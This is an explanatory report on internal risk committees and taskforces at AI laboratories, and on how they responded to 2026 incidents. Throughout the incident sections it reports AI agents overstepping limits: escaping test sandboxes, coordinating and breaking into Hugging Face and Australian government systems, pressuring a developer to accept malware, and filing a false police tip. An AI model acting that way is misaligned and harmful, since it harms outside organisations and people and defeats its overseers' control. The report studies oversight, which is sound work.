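# Internal risk taskforces for AI agents: who sits on them, what they may decide, and whether they change releases

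## What is a risk taskforce at an AI laboratory?

A risk taskforce at an AI laboratory is a temporary internal group that investigates or fixes a particular danger from the company's AI systems, usually after something has gone wrong. Laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI models, also have permanent groups that test models, advise on their dangers or decide whether to release them. In this report, "risk body" means any of these groups, temporary or permanent.

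Risk bodies drew new attention in 2026, after AI agents from several laboratories broke into outside organisations' computer systems. Most of what the public knows about these bodies comes from the laboratories themselves, and OpenAI has published the most. Its documents mainly describe how the company intends to work, which is weaker evidence than a record of what its staff did.

### Basic terms

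An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. The America First Policy Institute, a US policy organisation, distinguishes agents from chatbots by their access to tools such as code execution, web browsing and file management. For example, an agent asked to fix a bug can open the program's files, change the code, run it and try again, while a chatbot without such tools can only suggest a correction.

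*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. For example, a model is internally deployed when engineers use it to write their company's software before any customer can buy it.

A release decision is a decision to ship, restrict, delay or cancel a model or product for outside users. For example, a laboratory makes a release decision when it offers a new model only to a few security firms.

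A remit is the written statement of what a body covers, what triggers its work and what it may decide. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is responsible for "overseeing and reviewing" the company's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models, according to its remit as quoted by the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026).

Stop authority is the power to halt a training run, a test, internal use or a release without first getting a superior's consent. For example, an engineer has stop authority if they may shut down a training run overnight and explain the decision to executives in the morning.

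### The kinds of risk body

The names of these bodies are a poor guide to what they do, so it helps to sort them by their work. Some are teams that test models, such as OpenAI's Preparedness team. OpenAI set out that team's role in a December 2023 policy that also established a Safety Advisory Group, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The team may no longer exist. In *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*, Goryachev (2026) cites a Financial Times report of August 17, 2026 that OpenAI had merged it into other groups. This is weak evidence because it is a personal blog's account of a newspaper report, but if the account is right, other people at OpenAI now have to run the team's tests.

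The Safety Advisory Group, by contrast, consists of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company who read the test results and recommend what to do about them. Senior executives then decide, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions.

Other bodies respond to events instead of assessing models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, says that OpenAI maintains response teams for safety incidents. These teams contain the damage and establish the cause and extent of the incident, and the company may write a retrospective afterwards. A taskforce in the strict sense also responds to an event, but unlike a permanent response team, it is created for one problem and ends when the work is done.

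Laboratories also recruit outsiders. Coulton's *OpenAI* (2025), a short Bloomberg item, reported OpenAI's plan for a "Frontier Risk Council", an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners who would work closely with the company's teams. Such a council can point out things a company's own staff have missed, but the item describes only an advisory role, and a company can decline advice.

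### From test result to release

To see how the work is divided, suppose OpenAI plans to sell a coding agent that its staff suspect might be good at breaking into computers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the procedure and links levels of dangerous capability to the safeguards they require. The framework covers only what OpenAI calls severe harm: the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

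The testers begin with automated tests, for which they have already set the scores that would suggest a dangerous level of capability. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, with the best supporting software available, to learn how much a capable attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later find a better way to draw out the model's abilities.

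The scores go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the agent has crossed a capability threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", meaning slower and more expensive work such as having human experts attack the model or sending it to independent evaluators.

The framework has two thresholds for cybersecurity, a lower one called High and an upper one called Critical. An agent reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for instance by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. In 2025, OpenAI committed to halting further development at Critical until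 it had specified adequate safeguards.

If the imaginary agent reaches High, OpenAI's staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. They list the ways the agent could cause severe harm, match each with a protection, give evidence that the protections work and estimate the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group weighs both reports and may recommend the launch or ask for more evidence. If it finds the protections too weak, it may propose stronger ones or a different form of launch. OpenAI asks the group to keep its demands as targeted and non-disruptive as possible.

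Before any release decision is made, the group sends all its recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which can approve or reject them. The Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decisions and, with the full board, can delay a launch. *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024) describes an early case in which the committee reviewed the criteria for judging whether the o1 model was fit to launch, along with the results of its safety tests. OpenAI did not say what the committee concluded or whether it asked for any change.

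After the launch, staff are supposed to review a safeguard again if there is evidence that it is failing, and a response team handles incidents. Outside experts may contribute earlier, when the Safety Advisory Group wants an independent opinion or when OpenAI decides a model warrants outside testing.

Under the written rules, the imaginary agent could reach customers against the advice of the Safety Advisory Group if executives overruled the group and the board chose not to intervene. The testers and advisers cannot stop the launch, but they influence the outcome through the quality of their evidence and the awkwardness of ignoring it.

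### When a body counts as a taskforce

In this report, a risk taskforce is a body that an AI laboratory creates in response to a particular event, with a limited task and a limited period in which to do it. A permanent group that takes on extra work after an accident is not a taskforce, however urgent the work. Laboratories rarely use the word themselves, and OpenAI calls its own bodies teams, groups, committees and councils. The definition excludes the US government's "Super Intelligence Force", which Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes as a federal body that coordinates national policy. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* states that it has 120 days to report to the president.

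The Safety and Security Committee is a good test of the three conditions because it looks at first like a taskforce that became permanent. OpenAI (2024) announced it on May 28 of that year. Its "first task" was to evaluate and develop the company's safety processes over the next 90 days, then report to the full board. Counted from the announcement, the 90 days ended on August 26. OpenAI published the recommendations it was adopting on September 16, after the full board had reviewed them.

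The review had a limited task and period, but the committee's role was broader. In the May announcement, OpenAI also made it responsible for recommendations on critical safety and security decisions across the company's projects, with no end date. In September it became an oversight committee of the board, with more independence and power. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reported that the chief executive had left the committee and that it could now delay launches as well as make recommendations. Because OpenAI founded the committee as a standing body and gave it a taskforce's job first, "later made permanent" is a slightly misleading summary.

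It is harder to say what triggered OpenAI's safety committee. OpenAI said it had recently begun training its next frontier model and expected a new level of capability, but news coverage pointed to recent departures. BusinessLIVE's *OpenAI sets up safety committee as it starts training new model* (2024) noted that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had left the company earlier that month. They had led its Superalignment team, which worked to keep AI systems aligned with their intended objectives and which OpenAI had disbanded less than a year after creating it. Leike had accused the company of neglecting its safety culture in favour of "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). CNN ran its story under the headline *OpenAI announces new safety board after employee revolt* (2024).

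The timing makes the departures a plausible cause, but these accounts offer no other evidence, and a company can respond to a public quarrel and prepare for a new model in the same week. Neither explanation involves an AI system that had done any damage. A body set up after a break-in, by contrast, has logs to examine and a specific fault to look for.

### Why agents change the work

Having a committee review test results shortly before launch works fairly well for a chatbot, because its text mostly does harm only when someone outside the company reads it and acts on it. An agent can act on its own as soon as someone gives it tools. The laboratory's own staff are the first to do so, which means an agent can do harm before it is released.

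In 2026, OpenAI had incidents at both stages before release, training and testing. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on a later OpenAI post, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the internet's address system, on September 20 and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

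The remaining example, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), describes limited use by the company's own staff of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it. A body that relies on a report of test results could miss such failures too. Internal use also carries higher stakes than the word "internal" suggests because, according to ITHome, OpenAI's employees can give such models access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure.

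All three accounts come from OpenAI, which had reasons to present itself as open and quick to respond. But they are also admissions against its interest, and in all three, the trouble came before any release decision.

OpenAI's 2025 framework included some provisions for the period before launch. It covered significant agents that only the company's staff would use, if they represented a substantial increase in capability. It let OpenAI select a version of a model for review in the middle of development if forecasts suggested a severe risk. A model at the High level in cybersecurity also needed protections against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. But these provisions depend on someone recognising in advance that a model is dangerous, and the usual way to do that is to test a version that seldom refuses and has the best available tools. In the Hugging Face case, too, OpenAI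 was running the models with reduced safeguards to measure the full cyber risk. If reviewers start only when the Capabilities Report arrives, they are too late to consider whether the test is safe to run.

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues argued that laboratories needed bodies to oversee AI systems before any public release. They expected the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that built them, and some perhaps never to be released. They proposed an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which would together supervise decisions about internal use and enforce the company's rules through technical monitoring and human review.

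OpenAI has since moved its stated position in the same direction. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own protections. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, goes further. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration, and at that date it was still working on the framework to turn its guidelines into settled practice.

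## What did laboratories set up after the agent incidents of 2026?

After AI agents broke into outside organisations in 2026, the laboratories mostly gave more work to people and committees they already had. OpenAI's existing board committee oversaw its investigation, and the company moved staff to security and safety work and added to a response plan it had written earlier. After its agents entered Australian government systems, it also promised one new body, which it called a task force. Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed incidents too, but press coverage of them is almost entirely about what the models did rather than any reorganisation.

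### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face began with an OpenAI test. In July 2026, the company was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models had reduced safeguards, so the company relied on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, to contain the agents. It did not give the agents direct internet access.

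Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of them, which made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents that were stuck began looking for answers elsewhere. They reached the internet on July 8, shared discoveries on an improvised message board and guessed that Hugging Face might be storing the solutions. From July 11 to 13, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. They also broke into a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud company.

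Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI's summary does not include a count of the agents. METR, an outside evaluator, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI was slow to notice the break-in but fairly quick to announce it once it had. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity inside the company's network on July 19, although an internal team had seen related misbehaviour in late May. On July 20, staff linked the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion and notified Hugging Face. OpenAI told the public on July 21, ten days after the break-in began.

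### OpenAI's review

OpenAI assigned oversight of its investigation to an existing committee. In a post of July 21 that it later updated, OpenAI (2026) said it was reviewing the incident with external advisers and with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee. Staff were regularly briefing the committee on new infrastructure restrictions, which OpenAI accepted would slow its research. The company planned to take the completed review to both the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

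The outside advisers had narrower jobs. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, checked whether OpenAI correctly understood what the models had done in its own network and at Hugging Face, and how they had affected other companies. It also helped identify changes to OpenAI's technology and procedures. METR and Redwood Research, which both study the risks of advanced AI, assessed the models' behaviour separately.

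At first, OpenAI gave few details. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were demanding more information, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions the day before. A spokesperson promised a technical report but gave no date. OpenAI published the report on August 26, which was 36 days after its first announcement.

The review resembled a taskforce in that it had a clear trigger, one main task and a published result. But OpenAI presented it as work the company was doing with advisers, and did not announce a separate group with its own members and leader. This difference matters for establishing who was responsible for the findings. OpenAI's technical report states that the investigation and repairs went through the company's established safety governance. It describes what the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee do in general, but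 not what either concluded about this incident or asked the company to change.

The report concentrates on technical lessons. OpenAI wrote that it was "separately continuing to review" how it responds to alignment incidents, meaning cases in which models act against their developers' intentions during training and testing. For judging the company's risk bodies, knowing why staff did not act on the early signs is more useful than knowing how the agents got out, but in August OpenAI was still reviewing the staff's response.

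### Redirected staff and a much larger search

OpenAI also "redirected staff to work on security, safety, and alignment" while it paused some training, according to its August account. It did not say how many people moved, which teams they came from, or whether and when they would go back. It did say that the wider effort had required substantial engineering work and delayed its frontier research, so the effort was probably more than symbolic.

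The company began adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with clearer rules about who must respond and who may stop a run.

OpenAI's largest known effort is a review of its earlier training and tests, which it started after the Hugging Face incident to find other organisations that its agents had affected. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that by October 6 the company had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents. OpenAI was using its own models to help examine about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

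Judging by those figures, most of the money is probably going on computing rather than on investigators. OpenAI had dedicated about 7,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI models, to the work. If they run all day, the reported cost comes to about $3 per chip per hour, which is close to the cost of renting such chips. Relying on computing is a reasonable way to search a very large archive, but someone still has to decide what counts as an incident and which organisations to tell, and the figures do not show how many people have that job.

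Outsiders continued to report apparent incidents while the search went on. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) gives two examples from Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI systems:

- On September 25, Transluce reported that agents apparently originating from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the US Education Department's civil rights office. On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, and said it had found no evidence of a compromise.
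- On September 28, Transluce reported failed attempts on Library and Archives Canada, from May and June. It could not confidently link them to OpenAI, though they resembled activity that it had recently attributed to the company's agents. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings.

OpenAI may have missed these attempts in its own search, or it may have found them and not yet disclosed them. Either way, the public would have known less if it had relied on OpenAI alone.

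### Anthropic

On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked into outside organisations. In each, according to the Associated Press, the model was attempting a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it has to break into another machine on a network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had given the models a fictional scenario, but the organisations they entered were real. The company contacted the organisations but did not name them publicly.

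Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. If each incident occupied a single run, someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. A committee that looks at a sample of test results is therefore very unlikely to find this kind of failure. Finding it reliably requires searching the whole archive, as Anthropic did in this case and OpenAI is still doing.

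Even after a search of that size, Anthropic did not disclose everything at once. On October 9, it disclosed that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on July 18, twelve days before the company announced the three break-ins. The model had been generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police never received it.

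Anthropic published another case on October 23, after an internal review. During a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had created fake identities to pressure a software developer into accepting malware. The company found it very hard to get the model to abandon the attack once it had started, even after telling it that it was dealing with real people.

These three disclosures concern cybersecurity tests, practice tasks on live websites and a test run by an outside body, so a review limited to one of these activities might not reveal problems in the others. Anthropic has looked beyond its original three cases. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told an Australian parliamentary hearing on October 6 that the company had searched for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none, according to Information Age.

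In response to the police incident, Anthropic said it was changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely. The Associated Press does not mention a new risk body at Anthropic, but its timeline lists incidents and could easily leave out an internal reorganisation.

### Google and Meta

Meta disclosed on August 5 that one of its models had reached the internet and hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" in testing by Irregular, a start-up that carries out security tests for AI laboratories. On September 18, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also during Irregular's tests. The model guessed passwords in one case and found login details in a public repository in the other two.

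The Associated Press does not report a new taskforce, committee or redeployment of staff at either company. This is only weak evidence that neither company made such a change, for the same reason as with Anthropic. Still, as reported, both companies explained what went wrong in a test but did not say who inside the company is now responsible for preventing a repeat.

A spokesperson for the start-up Irregular said the Meta episode involved a problem in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A fault in one contractor's set-up could therefore affect several laboratories, and no single laboratory's risk body is well placed to investigate it. If Meta had created a taskforce to examine its own model and staff, the group might have learned little about the cause unless it could also inspect Irregular's systems and compare findings with Anthropic.

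### The Australian incidents

OpenAI's search of old activity led to its only announced task force. In mid-August, the company found that in June its models had gone further than it intended on Australian government websites during training and tests. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's explanation.

The most serious case involved Services Australia, which runs the country's Medicare health scheme. OpenAI had asked a model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics. When it had trouble finding the figure, it gained non-public access to a Medicare statistics service, ran commands there and retrieved internal files and credentials. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model had accessed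 anyone's medical records.

The other cases were less clear-cut. A model using a public crime map in New South Wales obtained technical logs and settings. In Victoria, agents used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system, and OpenAI could not say how much of the information should have been open to them. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried and failed to get around access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public already. IT-Online lists these four agencies, while Information Age counts at least five federal and state websites.

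OpenAI told Services Australia about the breach in early September, roughly three months after it happened and some weeks after OpenAI's staff found out. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that the company had emailed a generic account that the agency did not monitor around the clock. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 24, after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained that the company had taken too long to report it.

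### OpenAI's Australian task force

OpenAI apologised and announced a task force on September 28 (September 29 in Australia). According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*, the task force will bring in "independent Australian expertise" and write "practical policy recommendations" on the dangers of increasingly capable agents. It will focus on how OpenAI notifies and coordinates with the Australian government. In its announcement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI also said it aims more broadly to work with Australia on how developers and governments identify, disclose and respond to harmful behaviour by AI systems in cyberspace.

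The task force's quoted remit does not support The Queenslander's description of it as part of an attempt to control OpenAI's technology. The task force studies notification, so it can recommend when OpenAI should notify a government, but this would not have stopped the model from entering the Medicare service in June. OpenAI left that problem to technical controls, such as blocking live internet access in the research environments concerned.

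The task force's reported remit gives it no say over OpenAI's releases either. It makes policy recommendations, and the reported remit mentions no right to see models before launch, delay them or receive a formal answer from the executives. OpenAI decided to hold back a version of its Astra model shortly before it announced the task force, so the task force played no part in that decision.

The task force still has a purpose, because the Australian cases raise hard questions about notification. A company should obviously report the Services Australia breach, but it is less clear whether it should report a failed attempt to get past a login page or the use of a key that somebody had left exposed. Companies also have to decide when to report. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the October 6 hearing that the company had waited to understand more of the facts first. He said OpenAI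 had learned that it was better to tell people early, even with partial information, and to make sure it reached the right parts of government.

Early notice may lead agencies to spend time on alarms that turn out to be trivial. But Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not emailed the agency. If so, governments cannot rely on their own monitoring when a developer's warning comes late.

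The task force's independence is harder to assess. "Independent Australian expertise" could mean one academic adviser or a majority of the members, and the reported remit does not specify who selects the experts or whether they may publish disagreements with the company. According to reports of the announcement, OpenAI did not name a leader or set a deadline, and it does not appear to have announced appointments or findings since.

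Two other Australian measures are easy to confuse with the task force. One is OpenAI's offer of credits and technical help to strengthen the cyber defences of government and industry bodies. The credits come from a $1 billion fund that has so far mainly supported work in the United States. The other is the Australian government's own rapid response task force, which investigates the breach.

Australian politicians have meanwhile acted on the questions that OpenAI gave its task force. On October 12, the leaders of a parliamentary committee recommended that AI developers report incidents promptly and by clear deadlines, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. The committee also wanted independent experts to audit the leading companies, with access to their systems and a duty to report their findings to the government. On November 10, Albanese announced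 plans for an AI safety regulator. The regulator would enforce legal standards with financial penalties, and companies would have to notify the government rapidly of misaligned behaviour, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

If Parliament passes such a law, it will settle the main question of whether and when companies must report. The task force could still help with details such as whom to contact and what evidence to send, but advising on how to comply with rules is a smaller job than helping to design them. The government had aimed to introduce legislation by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027, so a task force with no announced members had little time to influence the bill.

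### New bodies or larger old ones?

There is good evidence that OpenAI enlarged existing structures, but little evidence that the other laboratories did. OpenAI used a board committee from 2024, an advisory group from 2023 and an existing response plan, then added staff, outside advisers and a great deal of computing power. The Australian task force is an exception, though it concerns relations with governments and has no reported role in training, testing or releasing models. It has a trigger and a limited task but no announced end, so it meets only two of the three conditions for a taskforce.

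OpenAI explains this approach in its technical report. The company found that misbehaviour by agents does not fit neatly into its old categories of safety incident and security incident, and may require specialists from several teams. It decided to centralise its response process and clarify who is responsible for what. The same finding could support a dedicated taskforce, but a permanent process seems sensible because agents have caused one incident after another. It can carry lessons forward, whereas a temporary group might disband just before the next incident.

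The people who run the existing process may also have to judge how it failed. Investigators with a separate leader and an obligation to publish would have been better placed to ask why staff let the tests continue. OpenAI's outside advisers provided some independence, but the company reviewed its own incident response internally.

The lack of an announced taskforce at Anthropic, Google or Meta is weak evidence that none exists. Companies can assemble a temporary team without telling anyone, and they have more reason to publicise a break-in that outsiders might discover than a staffing change. In the table comparing the responses, "not stated" means that the company statements and press reports named above do not give the information.

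| Response | Trigger | Form | Duration | Leader | Published output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's incident review | Hugging Face break-in | Internal review with outside advisers, under an existing board committee | 36 days from first announcement to report; review of its response process continued | Not stated | Technical report and summary, August 26 |
| OpenAI's redirected staff | Hugging Face break-in and preparations for Astra | Existing staff moved to security, safety and alignment | Not stated | Not stated | Brief mention in the August 26 summary |
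| OpenAI's search of past activity | Hugging Face break-in | Continuing review with help from AI models | Still under way in October | Not stated | Notices to more than 100 organisations; some public disclosures |
| OpenAI's Australian task force | Access to Australian government systems | New advisory body with independent Australian expertise | No announced deadline | Not stated | None reported |
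| Anthropic's review of test runs | Not stated | Internal review of more than 141,000 runs | Not stated | Not stated | Disclosure of three incidents, July 30 |
| Google's response | Break-ins during tests in May; press inquiry | Public confirmation; no new body reported | Not stated | Not stated | Statement, September 18 |
| Meta's response | Break-in during a misconfigured test | Public disclosure; no new body reported | Not stated | Not stated | Statement, August 5 |

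## Who sits on these bodies?

The laboratories gave most of the new work of 2026 to existing groups, so it matters who sits on them. OpenAI publishes the names of the directors who oversee its safety work, but its rules do not name the staff who advise on each model. The company has disputed a newspaper report that it disbanded its main testing team. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have named the people in charge of their main bodies, mostly in announcements made well before the agent incidents.

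### OpenAI's board committee

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Fortune (2024) listed three other members: Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Its announcement does not list the whole committee, so the table lists all five on the assumption that nobody has left.

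| Member | Background | Role on the company's own board |
|---|---|---|
| Zico Kolter (chair) | Professor who studies AI safety and the robustness of models | Non-voting observer |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora; former chief technology officer of Facebook | Director |
| Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general; former head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command | Director |
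| Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | Director |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher; adviser at a US government AI centre | Non-voting observer |

The right-hand column reflects the October 2025 split between OpenAI's Foundation and the company, now called OpenAI Group. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the Foundation appoints the company's directors and that most Foundation directors sit on both boards. Kolter is an exception. He can attend all the company's board meetings and see the information it receives about safety decisions (Fortune, 2025), but he cannot vote.

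OpenAI does not explain in that account who chooses the committee's members. New directors have often joined the committee when they were appointed to the board, as Nakasone, Kolter and Christiano did, so whoever recruits directors has a large influence on who oversees safety.

Christiano's arrival is the biggest change to the committee's expertise since 2024. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and he said he was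 not endorsing the company's safety practices by joining.

He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. The Foundation says he will recuse himself at the Center from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal applies only to his government work, so he can still examine OpenAI's models as a committee member.

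Christiano's appointment seems to address one complaint from Not For Private Gain, whose September review criticised OpenAI for not yet naming a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI had until late October to do so, and his observer role fits the requirement.

The same review also noted that all the committee's members are part-time. It found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. A director who wants to check a claim about a model may therefore have to ask the employees who made it. Kolter and Christiano know enough to ask good questions, but going through the logs of even one serious incident takes many hours.

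### The Safety Advisory Group

The public knows much less about the Safety Advisory Group, even though its members work more closely with the test results. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one-year terms and can be reappointed, and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs.

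The framework does not name anyone or reserve places for particular professions. It says only that the group should provide "a diversity of perspectives".

One member has been named in the press. In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the group for two months. Terms last one year and the chair rotates, so she may well have handed over since. A former employee told Obsolete they could never tell what OpenAI had promised or who was working on it, because safety procedures were so siloed. This is a single anonymous account, but it suggests that even colleagues did not always know whom to ask.

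OpenAI may have good reasons to keep the members' names private, such as protecting them from harassment or lobbying. It could still publish their professions and departments. Outsiders would then know whether the group includes a security engineer, for example, and how many members work on products.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other laboratories

Anthropic gives much of its internal risk work to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety framework. In October 2024, Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan would take over the post from Sam McCandlish. Both men are co-founders, and Kaplan was also the company's chief science officer. Naming one officer makes it clear who is responsible, but it also leaves much of the work to someone with another demanding job.

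Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from daily decisions. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of the company's directors. Anthropic named the first five in 2023, with Neil Buddy Shah, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, as chair. The others, including Christiano, came from policy research, charities and AI alignment. Christiano left in 2024, well before he joined OpenAI's committee. The trustees, not Anthropic's executives, elect their successors, whereas OpenAI's leadership chooses its advisory group.

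Google DeepMind described two councils in April 2025, both led by senior employees. Lila Ibrahim, its chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led its responsibility work, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led a separate council on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

At Microsoft, Natasha Crampton, a lawyer, has led the Office of Responsible AI. Meta's 2025 safety framework refers to a "leadership team" that approves models, and xAI's refers to "risk owners", but neither names them. Any of these people may have left their posts since, so the names show the kind of person each company has chosen, not necessarily who holds the post now.

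### The search for a head of preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team has had the most public changes of leadership. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it up in 2023 to evaluate models for severe dangers. In 2024, OpenAI moved him to another research role, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. Other researchers on the team left soon afterwards, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast': Sam Altman hires ex- Anthropic engineer*.

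On December 27, 2025, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI was looking for a new head of preparedness. The job offered $555,000 a year plus equity, according to Rogelberg's *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (2025). Altman warned that it would be stressful and that the new head would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately". The listing asked for someone to lead the technical strategy and execution of the Preparedness Framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025), which would put one person in charge of turning the written policy into tests and safeguards.

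The search took a little over five weeks. On February 3, 2026, Altman gave the job to Dylan Scandinaro, who had been on an AI safety team at Anthropic (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*). Before that, Scandinaro had spent more than two and a half years as a product manager at Google DeepMind, according to Mint. Altman called him "by far the best candidate" he had met for the role and said they would work together on changes across the company.

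By August 18, Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. He had held the post for at most six and a half months, and that period included the Hugging Face break-in.

### Did OpenAI disband the Preparedness team?

On August 17, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the newspaper said senior staff in separate teams had taken over areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI reportedly described the change as "streamlining" before it sold shares to the public. Altman had asked employees to cut back on "side quests" and focus on the core ChatGPT business.

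An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report the next day, telling Engadget, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget added that Scandinaro's departure from the role was the only change to the team, and apologised for its original story.

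The Next Web instead kept its original article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), and put OpenAI's denial above it. In an accompanying note, it said that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed the assignment of risks to different senior staff.

The two sides agree that OpenAI has senior people in charge of separate subjects, who OpenAI says answer to Jain, but disagree about whether these people and their staff still form one team. Both descriptions could be partly right, since a team can keep its name and most of its people after losing its leader, while its members work increasingly with other groups. It would help to know whether the subject leads still share staff and a budget, and whether they agree on a common assessment of each model, but OpenAI's short statement doesn't cover this.

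Engadget referred to "staff cuts", but Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. The safest conclusion is that OpenAI kept specialists in each subject but no longer had a single head of preparedness between them and Jain.

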